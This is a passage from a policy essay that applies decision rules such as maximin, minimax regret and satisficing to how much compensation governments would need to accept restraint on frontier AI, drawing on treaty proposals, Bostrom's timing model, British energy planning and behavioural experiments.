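Trials could settle part of this. One team could try to hide a training run while another looked for it, to measure how long detection takes. Governments could then compare that with how long a rival needs to build capacity. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and recommends that countries give four months' notice before withdrawing from an agreement.

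The safety of restraint also depends on whether a temporary lead is decisive. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced systems first. If the outcome depends on who reaches those systems first, the follower's temporary lead does limited harm, and restraint looks safer under maximin and satisficing.

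### A catastrophe that restraint does not prevent

A government can keep its side of an agreement and still suffer from another country's mistake. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the halt worldwide, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Most other countries would have even less influence over whether anyone loses control of AI.

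If loss of control has a value of −100 whether or not the government restrains itself, the worst outcome is −100 with development and −100 + T with restraint, where T is the transfer. Maximin then favors restraint for any positive transfer, provided money still has value after the catastrophe. If everyone is dead, or money is worthless for some other reason, the two options tie regardless of the transfer's size. A government could break the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, −10 and −40 + T, and would then ask for a transfer of 30 in exchange for restraint.

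| Who can lose control of AI | Maximin | Minimax regret | Satisficing, floor of −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| This government only, if it develops | −60 | 100 | 20 |
| Others, whatever it does; transfer keeps its value | 0 | 150 | 80 |
| Others, whatever it does; transfer becomes worthless | Tie at any positive transfer | 152.5 | No transfer is enough |
| Either could happen; transfer keeps its value | 0 | 100 | 80 |

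The last row is probably the most realistic and separates the rules most clearly. There, a catastrophe that the government cannot prevent, like the asteroid in the earlier example, leaves the minimax-regret price at 100 but moves the maximin price from −60 to 0. This seems a serious weakness in maximin, since restraint could still prevent most of the danger.

A government that uses probabilities can count a lower chance of catastrophe as a benefit of restraint. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that harms both. If the harm is large enough compared with the benefit of winning, each state prefers to pause even if its rival races. If the harm is smaller, a pause may depend on trust, or the leader may pause while the follower races. If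 the harm is small and the states are nearly level, both race. Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a moratorium at present but expect more as governments take the danger more seriously.

The effect of restraint on the total risk depends partly on whether the first country to build the most advanced systems can remove the danger from the other country's. In Gan's scenario, if it can, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent when both countries race, and a 24-month joint pause lowers it to 7 per cent. If it can't, the same pause only lowers the chance from 99 to 79 per cent.

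Evidence that one country could protect the rest would therefore strengthen the case for restraint by the leaders. For other countries, the useful evidence is a count of who could build dangerous systems, including how many AI chips are outside monitored facilities. A country with no AI laboratory might still be pivotal if it makes chips or the machines that produce them. If a country's participation would change nothing, its government would have no reason under maximin to make sacrifices for an agreement.

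### A deadly status quo

The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects to treating life without advanced AI as safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises average life expectancy if

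(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

If AI added only 20 years of life, the same comparison would give a limit of 33 per cent.

Waiting can make a launch safer, but people die in the meantime. Let p be the risk today, r the rate at which safety research reduces it, m₀ the present yearly death rate (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The delay that gives people now alive the most years is

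(1/r) × ln[ p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

or no delay if this is negative. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

When safety research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, a short wait is enough. In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after a system is ready, because researchers can then study the system itself. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before wide release, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A treaty that stops development beforehand would do nearly the opposite.

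The 97 per cent figure depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one now. With the 3 per cent discount rate that Bostrom uses in later versions, the limit in the simple comparison falls to 44 per cent, or to 72 per cent if life after the launch is also twice as good.

Critics mostly object to what the model leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says the model counts only people now alive, and measures their well-being while largely ignoring their other preferences. He expects most people would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss.

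In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the researcher Jan Kulveit says that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Another commenter says that the paper's model omits outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

Bostrom replies that the paper explores one moral view, which may be part of a better one, and doesn't recommend a policy. He adds that voters and governments also give little weight to people in the distant future. That fairly describes most public spending, but governments don't treat human extinction as equivalent to everyone dying of old age. A government that cares at all about having successors should accept much less risk than the model allows.

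The cautious rules produce very different results when applied to Bostrom's figures. In those figures, developing AI leads to either 1,400 or 0 years of life per person, and restraint leads to 40.

- Maximin still favours restraint, because 40 years is better than none.
- Minimax regret favours developing, because restraint could miss 1,360 years while developing could lose only 40. Sufficient compensation would be 660 years of life per person, which no treaty could provide.
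- Satisficing depends on the floor. Restraint passes without payment if 40 more years is enough. If the government insists on 100, restraint fails, and a transfer helps only as far as it buys longer lives.

A government using maximin would have no reason to prefer restraint if it described the worst outcome of both options as "everyone alive today eventually dies". If it also counted future generations, restraint would again have the better worst outcome, because there would still be people after everyone alive today had died.

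Medical research could do more than moral argument to settle this challenge. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer delay. If specialised AI, or researchers without it, could slow ageing, a country would lose far less by giving up superintelligence. If trials kept failing because of problems that only much more capable systems could plausibly solve, the country would seem to lose more through restraint. Surveys could also test Häggström's prediction about the risks people would accept.

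### A long halt or a ten-year delay

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt that could last for decades. It would ban research that advances towards superintelligence, as well as training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit that some existing models already exceed. People could keep using existing AI and developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

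They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, since other industries guard against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. A five-year pause might be enough, but nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe, and leaders can shorten a long halt if the problem proves easy. Among other conditions, they would want to see researchers solve safety problems reliably for years before leaders lift the halt.

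The AI Futures Project shares the fear of extinction but wants development to continue slowly and in public. Its announcement of the scenario *AI 2040* says superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, so the deal delays it by about ten years. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a discussion of the scenario, say the slowdown would still involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year". Countries would therefore give up much less than under a halt.

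Bostrom's model allows a rough comparison of the two. Suppose the delay removed all the risk but brought no medical progress. For people now alive, waiting ten years would be better than launching at once if the starting risk were above 21 per cent, and waiting thirty years would be better if it were above 51 per cent. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, these thresholds fall to 19 and 36 per cent. A 10 per cent risk would justify neither delay, so Scher and colleagues' case depends on valuing something beyond the remaining lifespans of people now alive, such as the survival of humanity.

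Under minimax regret, sufficient compensation depends heavily on whether restraint gives up the windfall or only postpones it. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a windfall of 300 that arrives ten years late is worth about 223, so restraint gives up only 77. If the delay also prevents the loss of 100 from losing control, sufficient compensation falls from 100 to about −12, meaning the government would pay for the agreement. With a thirty-year delay, sufficient compensation is about 38. Under maximin and satisficing, it stays at −60 and 20 respectively, because the worst outcome of restraint is still a breakout.

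Maximin and satisficing instead favour whichever plan would do less damage if it collapsed. Plan A does worse on this test because its stock of computing power keeps growing. Forethought suggests limiting hardware growth at first and relying on better software for progress, although that may be a less safe way to build more capable systems. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection to their own plan, which leaves AI chips in existence. A country could therefore break out quickly, whereas rebuilding a dismantled supply chain might take a decade or more.

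Restraint delays AI's gains only if it eventually ends, and Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation works out when development can safely resume. Until governments believe that a pause will end, those using minimax regret have reason to treat the windfall as permanently lost under restraint.

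## Which rules governments follow in practice

Governments would have to decide what any AI treaty is worth, but few announce a decision rule. The operator of Britain's electricity system is an exception. Every year it recommends how much generating capacity to secure for a winter several years ahead. Securing too little could cause blackouts, while securing too much makes customers pay for idle power stations. There are no agreed probabilities for future demand, so the operator used minimax regret, which it called "least worst regret".

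### Least worst regret in British energy planning

Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, reworks the operator's 2015 recommendation, which covered 19 scenarios for the winter of 2019–20. In each scenario, the yearly cost of a given capacity is

£17,000 × expected shortage in megawatt-hours + £49,000 × capacity in megawatts

An extra megawatt therefore costs £49,000 a year and saves £17,000 for every hour in which customers need it. If the operator knew which scenario would occur, it should add capacity until it expected 2.88 hours of shortage a year (49,000/17,000). The regret of any other capacity is how much more it would cost than this one.

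The operator recommended 47.9 gigawatts after considering only 19 possible capacities, one for each scenario. Zachary allows any capacity and gets 47.8 gigawatts. Two scenarios determine the result, one with low demand and one with a cold winter, and neither was among the report's five main scenarios. The other 17 could change without affecting the answer, as long as none became more extreme than these two. Zachary therefore warns that analysts should take most care over scenarios that may look minor.

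In the payoff table, the minimax-regret price is halfway between the limits that dominance sets. For electricity, the rule gives a more cautious answer than the midpoint, because the cost of shortages rises roughly exponentially as capacity falls, while the cost of spare capacity rises linearly. If the most demanding scenario has ten times the expected shortage of the least demanding one at any given capacity, Zachary's formula puts the chosen capacity 59 per cent of the way from the lowest ideal capacity to the highest. If the ratio is 100, the figure is 67 per cent.

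Expected cost gives almost the same answer as least worst regret here. The best capacity is 47.7 gigawatts if the five main scenarios are equally likely, and 48.0 if all 19 are. The extra 0.3 gigawatts would cost about £15 million a year, out of a total of about £2.3 billion for capacity. Zachary explains that the two rules agree closely because the scenarios have regret curves of similar shape and are spread fairly evenly between the extremes. The choice between developing and restraining AI has neither feature, and the prices derived from the payoff table range from −60 under maximin to 100 under minimax regret.

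The operator, now called the National Energy System Operator (NESO), also applies the rule to new transmission lines. According to NESO, a 2017 review found that repeating the regret analysis each year was the best way to judge what the network needs. In an earlier review, NESO argued that the alternatives to scenarios risk oversimplifying the future.

Consultants and academics, including Zachary, later advised NESO to replace the least worst regret rule. The report *CSNP* (Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) tests the rule on the 32 possible combinations of five network upgrades, across four scenarios. The rule selects all five upgrades. But if building all five costs £10 million (0.04 per cent) more in one scenario, the rule selects only four.

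This example is less damaging to the rule than it looks, because the two plans were almost equally good and choosing the wrong one would cost little. A better criticism is that the rule doesn't show how close the plans are. Palmer and colleagues prefer robust Bayesian analysis, which calculates each plan's expected cost under many different sets of probabilities. Building everything was best in 99.4 per cent of those sets before the change in cost, and the smaller plan was best in 57 per cent afterwards.

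Analysts can apply the same method to the payoff table. If they sampled all possible probabilities for the four states evenly, restraint would have the higher average payoff in 18 per cent of cases without a transfer, 50 per cent with a transfer of about 48, and 90 per cent with a transfer of about 153. Sampling evenly is itself a judgement about probability, as with the simulated windfalls in robust decision-making.

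Palmer and colleagues also compared several other rules that a government might use for AI. They rejected maximin, partly because it ignores potential gains, and thought robust decision-making might be too complex to explain. Ease of explanation made up 19 per cent of each rule's score, and handling uncertainty made up 9 per cent. Robust Bayesian analysis came first and least worst regret second. The weights came partly from a survey with only seven responses, but they may help explain why a public body might choose a rule for reasons that decision theory leaves out. NESO's *tCSNP2 Refresh methodology* still uses least worst regret.

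### The American worst-case rule

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, an office of the US president, adopted a rule that resembled maximin. The rule applied when a federal agency was reviewing a project's environmental effects and could not obtain important information, or could obtain it only at exorbitant cost. The agency had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm. If it went ahead, it had to describe the worst case and indicate how probable that was. The council later withdrew the rule in a notice that quotes its text (Council on Environmental Quality, 1986).

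The rule specified what agencies had to write but left the decision to them. An agency could describe a catastrophe, call it improbable and still approve the project. Maximin would have required the agency to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, whatever the odds.

Even this modest requirement was contentious. In 1983 the Council on Environmental Quality proposed applying it only to harms that reached some minimum probability, but dropped the idea after critics said this would weaken the study of unlikely disasters. The Council (1985) then worried that courts were using the requirement to push agencies beyond the "rule of reason", a legal principle under which agencies need not discuss remote and highly speculative consequences. It proposed ending the requirement and received 184 comments, 81 of them from business and industry. Most supported an amendment.

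In its final notice, the Council called worst-case analysis "an unproductive and ineffective method" that can lead to "endless hypothesis and speculation". One commenter suspected that agencies simply didn't want to admit the harm their own programmes might do. The Council replied that the new rule would not let them avoid this. It accepted that agencies could prepare a worst-case analysis, and objected only that the technique was flawed.

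Under the replacement rule, agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes if the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence and did not rest on "pure conjecture". They had to include responsible opposing views, but no longer had to say how likely the harm was. Weiss, in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, describes the new test as a probability threshold, but the Council treats credibility as a standard for the evidence and sets no minimum probability.

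That distinction would matter for AI because officials could disagree widely about the chance of loss of control and still agree that the research behind the concern is credible. But the Council defined credible evidence by theories and methods that scientists generally accept, and people dispute which ones meet that standard for a technology without precedent.

Masterman (1989), in *Worst Case Analysis*, reports that a federal appeals court kept ordering worst-case analyses after the requirement was replaced in 1986, because it held that the underlying law required them. The Supreme Court rejected that view later in 1989. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) then withdrew all of the Council's environmental review rules, including the 1986 replacement.

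### How climate negotiators treat unknown odds

Officials may follow an unwritten rule, which researchers can look for in the choices officials make in experiments. For *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti interviewed 80 people from 49 countries at the Paris climate conference in December 2015. Forty-three were negotiators, and most of the others came from campaign groups and universities.

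Each person could bet on the colour of a ball from one of two urns, and a correct bet was worth €50. One in every 50 participants played for real money. One urn, which held 50 red and 50 black balls, was always part of the pair. The alternatives were:

- an urn with 100 balls of a single colour, which a coin toss would decide
- an urn about which two experts disagreed, one saying that every ball was red and the other that every ball was black
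- an urn with 100 balls in unknown proportions.

Someone who maximises expected utility and has no reason to favour either colour should be indifferent between all four urns, but only 18 per cent of the policymakers were. Asked to choose between the urn with known odds and the urn with unknown proportions, 57.5 per cent preferred the known odds, 15 per cent preferred the unknown proportions and 27.5 per cent were indifferent. Among 189 Italian university students, 70.4 per cent preferred the known odds.

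The urn with the two experts is the closest to AI, where respected specialists give very different estimates. About half the policymakers preferred known odds to a bet that depended on which expert was right. Maxmin expected utility describes this dislike of unknown odds, and in the earlier example that rule lowered sufficient compensation from 29 to 1. But it favours restraint only if the outcome of restraint is less uncertain than the alternative. A government that knew little about the chance of breakout might be reluctant to sign a treaty for the same reason.

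Berger and Bosetti's urn experiment also left out other players. Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues, in *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, studied a game in which a group succeeds only if its members together contribute enough. If people focused on the worst case, they would contribute more when the odds and the required total were ambiguous. Among 1,500 people in Spain, ambiguity had no effect on average. This game resembles a treaty more closely than drawing from an urn does, so the urn result is a poor guide to how states would treat each other.

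### Groups that chose a floor

*Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tests Rawls's prediction that people who don't know their own place in society would make the worst-off as well off as possible. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports a larger set of experiments with students in Canada, the United States and Poland.

Groups of five discussed how to share out income and then voted on a principle, in most cases unanimously. In the basic version, the researchers picked an income distribution that fitted the chosen principle and randomly assigned each member a place in it, so members had to choose without knowing whether they would be rich or poor.

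Of the 81 groups that made a choice, about three-quarters wanted a guaranteed minimum income and, above that, the highest possible average. Ten groups wanted the highest average with no minimum, and a few wanted to limit the gap between rich and poor. Only one group chose Rawls's principle. In North America, the minimum averaged between $10,000 and $11,500 a year, slightly above the researchers' $10,000 poverty line. The Polish groups set it at nearly $20,000.

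In the discussions, participants said they didn't want anyone to starve, but also wanted to reward work and keep a chance of becoming rich. A government that applied this reasoning to AI would first rule out any option with an intolerable outcome in some state of the world, then choose the remaining option with the highest average. In the payoff table, with the probabilities used earlier, a floor of −20 would make sufficient compensation 20. With a floor of −100, both options would pass and the government would choose by the average, giving 29.

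The experiment is evidence against strict maximin, because almost nobody chose that rule even in Rawls's setting, which is the most favourable to it. The experiment is weaker evidence for a floor in AI policy, since participants had only small sums at stake and none of the outcomes was ruinous.

### What a laboratory says about a cabinet

These studies can show that a rule comes naturally to people. If almost nobody follows strict maximin when choosing incomes, a minister who proposes it will probably have to persuade colleagues. The results from Paris also suggest that experience of scientific uncertainty does not lead people to choose by expected value.

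A cabinet decides in very different conditions from those in these experiments. Its members have advisers, voters and rivals, and can ask for more research. They usually know who would bear a loss, whereas Frohlich and Oppenheimer hid that information to make their groups impartial. A minister who avoids a €50 bet with unknown odds might still accept the unknown risks of AI because an ally insists or an election is near. Berger and Bosetti acknowledge that their bets differ greatly from the decisions policymakers face at work and that evidence linking such bets to behaviour elsewhere is fairly scarce.

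### What the United States and China say about AI

American statements often stress the danger of falling behind. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, and in it President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". At the Washington summit in September 2026, Trump resisted curbs on AI while President Xi Jinping asked for safeguards (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Trump rejected global regulation again in November (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

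Chinese leaders speak more often about control. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to "ensure AI is always under human control", in DW's translation. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes another passage from Xi on the need to "forestall loss of control", and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's 2025 warning against "reckless competition among countries". MIRI campaigns for an international halt, so it had reason to select encouraging statements.

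The US and Chinese positions overlap. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After they met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

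A government's fear of falling behind in AI doesn't show which decision rule it follows. It may be trying to minimize regret, because it is comparing the country's position with the one it could have had. But a government following maximin would express the same fear if it thought conquest by a rival was the worst possible outcome, and so would one maximizing expected value if it expected a large average gain from AI.

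A floor requires a government to give up other things when necessary to keep it. Chinese statements seem to treat human control as a floor, but they rarely say what China would give up for it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs compares development and security to the two wings of a bird and says that they reinforce each other, but this leaves open what to do when they conflict. The meaning of "control" is also unclear. Scholars in DigiChina's *Forum* point out that in Chinese AI policy it can refer to political control or cybersecurity, among other things. A government could therefore meet a floor defined in those terms and still lose control of an advanced system.

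Governments may also use public statements to bargain. A country that wants a large transfer has reason to emphasise how much it would lose by holding back, and one that is behind in AI has reason to call for restraint, whatever it thinks of the danger. In an earlier round of talks, Chinese officials objected strongly to American export controls on AI chips, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The officials may have hoped that cooperation on safety would help loosen those controls.

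How a government's demands change in response to offers would be better evidence of which rule it follows. Protection against breakout would appeal to a government that uses maximin, while a promised share of any windfall would appeal to one that uses minimax regret. A government that follows expected value would respond to both offers, and also to new evidence about the probabilities. No state has yet negotiated over a transfer for giving up frontier AI, so this evidence does not exist yet.

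### When ministries use different rules

Even then, an observer might misread the result, because ministries within a government may use different rules. Suppose a defence ministry uses maximin and would pay 60 for the agreement, a finance ministry uses expected value and asks for 29, and a science ministry uses minimax regret and asks for 100. If all three must consent, the government needs a transfer of 100. If two are enough, it needs 29. If the defence ministry decides alone, the government would pay 60. An outsider who saw a demand for 100 might wrongly conclude that the whole government used minimax regret.

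It therefore matters which officials are in charge. Geopolitechs reports that a regional department of the foreign ministry led China's side in the earlier talks, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance. Diplomats who handle relations with America may care more about the wider relationship than about the risk of losing control of AI.

Someone must also decide which futures to consider. Britain's electricity operator left one of the government's scenarios out of its final analysis because the operator's advice had to be independent. The omission did not change the result, but a similar one could change the estimated loss from restraining AI.

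### Decisions of a comparable size

There seems to be no public record of a government using maximin, minimax regret or a fixed floor for a decision with stakes as high as those of frontier AI. The clearest example of a government using any of these rules is the British case, where the worst outcome is an expensive electricity shortage. The American rule covered projects that might have been catastrophic, but it left the choice to the agency.

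The British operator can also correct its mistakes because it reviews its network plans every year. A poor recommendation may therefore cost money for a while without determining the country's future. A government could review its AI decision just as often, but a review would come too late after an irreversible loss of control. Energy planners' experience is thus most relevant to the reversible parts of a treaty, such as the size of yearly payments or the amount of monitoring.

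## How much compensation each rule requires

Countries could revise a treaty's yearly payments as they learned more, but they would need a figure to start from. The table below compares the compensation each rule requires, then shows how it changes when one payoff is changed at a time. The probabilities are 10 per cent for loss of control, 60 per cent for ordinary technology, 10 per cent for the windfall and 20 per cent for breakout. The satisficing government has a floor of −20, and robust decision-making has a ceiling of 100 on regret.

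| Payoffs | Expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret | Satisficing | Robust decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 29 | −60 | 100 | 20 | 200 on windfall |
| Windfall worth 1,000, not 300 | 99 | −60 | 450 | 20 | 900 on windfall |
| Loss of control at −1,000, not −100 | −61 | −960 | −350 | 20 | 200 on windfall |
| Breakout costs the restrained state 150, not 40 | 51 | 50 | 100 | 130 | 200 on windfall, 40 on breakout |

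The compensation required under the expected-value rule responds to all three changes. Under maximin it depends only on loss of control and breakout, and under minimax regret only on the windfall and loss of control. Under satisficing it depends only on breakout, the one state in which the outcome of restraint falls below the floor.

No rule always requires the most compensation. Among the four flat transfers, minimax regret requires the most in the first two rows, and satisficing requires the most in the last two. The satisficing amount is hardest to defend in the third row, where the government still asks for 20 to avoid a possible loss of 1,000.

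### Paying only in some states

A flat transfer is often a wasteful way to satisfy these governments. The small state with a hostile neighbour, which would lose 150 under breakout, would accept payments limited to certain states of the world:

| Rule | Flat transfer | Targeted payment | Average cost of targeted payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 51 | Any payments that average 51 | 51 |
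| Maximin | 50 | 50 on breakout | 10 |
| Minimax regret | 100 | 200 on windfall, 40 on breakout | 28 |
| Satisficing | 130 | 130 on breakout | 26 |

Minimax regret requires the same targeted payments as robust decision-making because the largest regret from developing happens to equal the ceiling of 100.

Targeting compensation to particular outcomes saves money when the payers weigh outcomes by probability and the recipient doesn't. With an expected-value government, it saves nothing if the government and the payers agree about the odds, but it can save a lot if they disagree. Suppose that, in the original table, the government puts the chance of a windfall at 20 per cent and the chance of ordinary technology at 50 per cent. It would ask for 58.5 in cash whatever happens, or about 293 paid only if the windfall occurs. For payers who put the chance of a windfall at 5 per cent, the expected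 cost of the conditional payment would be only about 15.

For a maximin government, the most useful compensation is protection against breakout, such as a defence guarantee. Monitoring also helps if it gives enough warning to limit the damage. If early warning cut the small state's loss from 150 to 100, the compensation it requires would fall from 50 to zero under maximin and from 130 to 80 under satisficing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes comparing agreements by how much defecting first would improve a country's chance of winning the race.

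A government using minimax regret needs a claim on any windfall from AI. A satisficing government needs compensation in whatever terms its floor is defined. If the floor is a standard of living, the compensation could be a guaranteed income or access to useful AI systems, but the guarantee must hold in the worst scenario as well as the likely ones.

### What existing proposals offer

Scher and colleagues propose a halt that would offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. These benefits suit governments that use maximin or satisficing. The proposal does not offer a government using minimax regret a claim on a windfall, although Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt gives up beneficial capabilities and the American lead in AI.

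Scher and colleagues would keep economic sanctions in reserve. A sanction that lowered a country's payoff from developing AI by 20 in every state of the world would reduce the compensation it requires for restraint by 20 under expected value, maximin and minimax regret. The compensation required under satisficing would not change, because developing AI already falls short of the floor and restraint still needs 20 to reach it.

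*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists three inducements to join from earlier treaty proposals. Members could run a joint research laboratory, share AI resources and technology, or refuse to trade AI products with countries that lack certification from an international body. Scholefield and colleagues consider benefit-sharing and trade the most promising. A trade restriction works like a sanction on countries that stay out.

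*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides benefit-sharing into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. Chips and technical knowledge are a poor reward for restraint because they would help the recipient break the agreement later. The paper also cites models in which sharing technology narrows the gap between countries and makes them race harder.

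Access to finished systems is safer, but a supplier can withdraw it. A country whose hospitals and tax offices depended on foreign AI would be open to threats, so revocable access doesn't really secure a floor. Models that anyone can download don't have this problem, but nobody can recall them if they turn out to be dangerous, which limits this kind of compensation to fairly weak systems.

Money is the most flexible of the three. The best-known proposal for sharing a windfall is *The Windfall Clause* (2019), under which AI companies would promise to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits. They would make this promise before any of them had a serious prospect of earning that much. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that signing costs a company little expected revenue because a windfall is unlikely. The clause would benefit humanity broadly, but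 a treaty would have to direct some of the money to the governments that had agreed to hold back.

Dennis and colleagues describe another option, a public fund that buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends internationally. The fund's value would rise with the industry's, so its payments would be largest when a country had given up the most. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI agents largely wrote from Chen's outline, models such shares as partial insurance against AI that displaces people's incomes. The insurance is partial because founders and early investors hold much of the equity privately, and some of the companies that will matter may not exist yet. The risk of extinction further lowers the value of this insurance.

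*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution and technology transfer with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. This is close to exchanging benefits for restraint.

Most of these plans assume that somebody keeps developing AI, so they suit an arrangement in which a few leading countries continue and share the proceeds with the rest. Under a treaty that stopped everyone, there would be no AI windfall to share, and a claim on future proceeds would have no value until the restrictions ended.

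### How the restrictions would end

Finke recommends a fixed initial period of five years, after which the parties would relax the limits under agreed conditions, extend the agreement by two years or end it. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last decades.

Under minimax regret, a government needs little or no compensation to accept a delay as short as five years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the delay reduces the value of a 300 windfall by about 41. If five years is long enough to prevent the loss of 100 from losing control, the government would pay about 29 for the agreement. If the delay only postpones that loss, it reduces the loss by about 14, and the government would ask for about 14 in compensation.

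A fixed term also makes the total bill predictable. But Finke considers the date a poor indicator of whether the danger has fallen. Progress in safety research and in society's preparations would be a more accurate condition, but it is harder to verify.

Finke warns that some parties may work to keep an agreement in force even after AI has become safe. A country that receives large yearly compensation payments would have a reason to do this, and the countries that pay would have a reason to declare AI safe too early. The parties could weaken both incentives by reducing the payments on a fixed schedule and giving the recipient a share of the gains once development resumes.

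Since Finke would also let a country withdraw at four months' notice, the payers should avoid handing over several years' money at once. With monthly or quarterly instalments, they would lose little if the recipient left.

### Whether the payer would pay

Targeted payments look cheap because they are mostly promises, which the payer may not keep. The payer could easily afford them after a windfall, and Chen argues that explosive growth would make even very wasteful transfers affordable, but by then the payer might no longer need anything from the recipient. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could bind themselves in advance to share the benefits of superintelligence, because the winner would have no incentive to share afterwards.

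*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the similar problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty, which the paper calls the "power shift problem", is that a penalty that looks severe today may mean little to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Spending money now to show good faith doesn't help much either, since a country that planned to break its word would gladly spend the same amount. A country's leaders may also change, or want different things once they have more power.

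One of their more speculative remedies is escrow, in which a third party holds assets that the country forfeits if it breaks its promise. The deposit has to be large, because a payer that owes 200 after a windfall and has deposited only 60 saves 140 by defaulting. A minimax-regret government that lists default as a possible state can count on only the 60, so its regret after a windfall is 240. An expected-value government that puts the chance of default at one half would still value the promise at 130.

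Patell and Guest suggest several ways to keep a deposit valuable. It could grow with the payer's economy, or consist of things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. The payer could also keep many of its AI chips in another country that could seize or destroy them, and use them remotely. For a treaty on restraint, the host should not be the country receiving the compensation, because it could use the chips for its own breakout. But a payer with powerful enough AI might take the deposit back by force.

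Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations foreign aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023. They expect potential recipients to be sceptical of larger promises about AI.

In a breakout, money may buy little and the payer may itself be under threat. If a flat transfer loses all its value in that state, the transfer required in the original table rises from 29 to about 36 under expected value and stays at 100 under minimax regret. But no transfer satisfies the government with a floor of −20, or the small state if it uses maximin. They need equipment, troops or supplies that are already in place.

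### Claiming to follow the most expensive rule

A government could also lie about its rule, since nobody can inspect the rule a cabinet uses and a ministry could defend any of them in public. In the original table, a government that secretly used maximin would pay 60 for the agreement, but it could claim to use minimax regret and demand 100. With the higher cost of breakout, it would do better to claim a floor of −20 and demand 130.

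The payers can make lying less attractive by offering a choice of payments instead of cash. Suppose they offer either 30 on breakout or 295 on windfall:

- A maximin government chooses the breakout payment, which raises its worst outcome from −40 to −10. The windfall payment would leave its worst outcome at −40.
- A government with a floor of −20 also chooses the breakout payment, because only that one gets it above the floor.
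- A government using minimax regret chooses the windfall payment, which cuts its regret in that state from 300 to 5.
- An expected-value government chooses the windfall payment too. It is worth 29.5 on average, just above the 29 that the government needs.

A maximin government that pretended to use minimax regret would receive a claim that was worthless under maximin. The breakout payment costs the payers 6 on average and the windfall payment 29.5, both far less than a flat transfer of 100. The method works less well if a government can sell its claim, because the cash from a sale is useful in every state. Real governments also care about more than one thing, and some would take the windfall payment because it is larger.

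Linking payments to results also discourages exaggerated forecasts. Under minimax regret, a government can get a larger flat transfer by persuading the others to expect a larger windfall. It gains nothing by doing this if the payment depends on the actual windfall.

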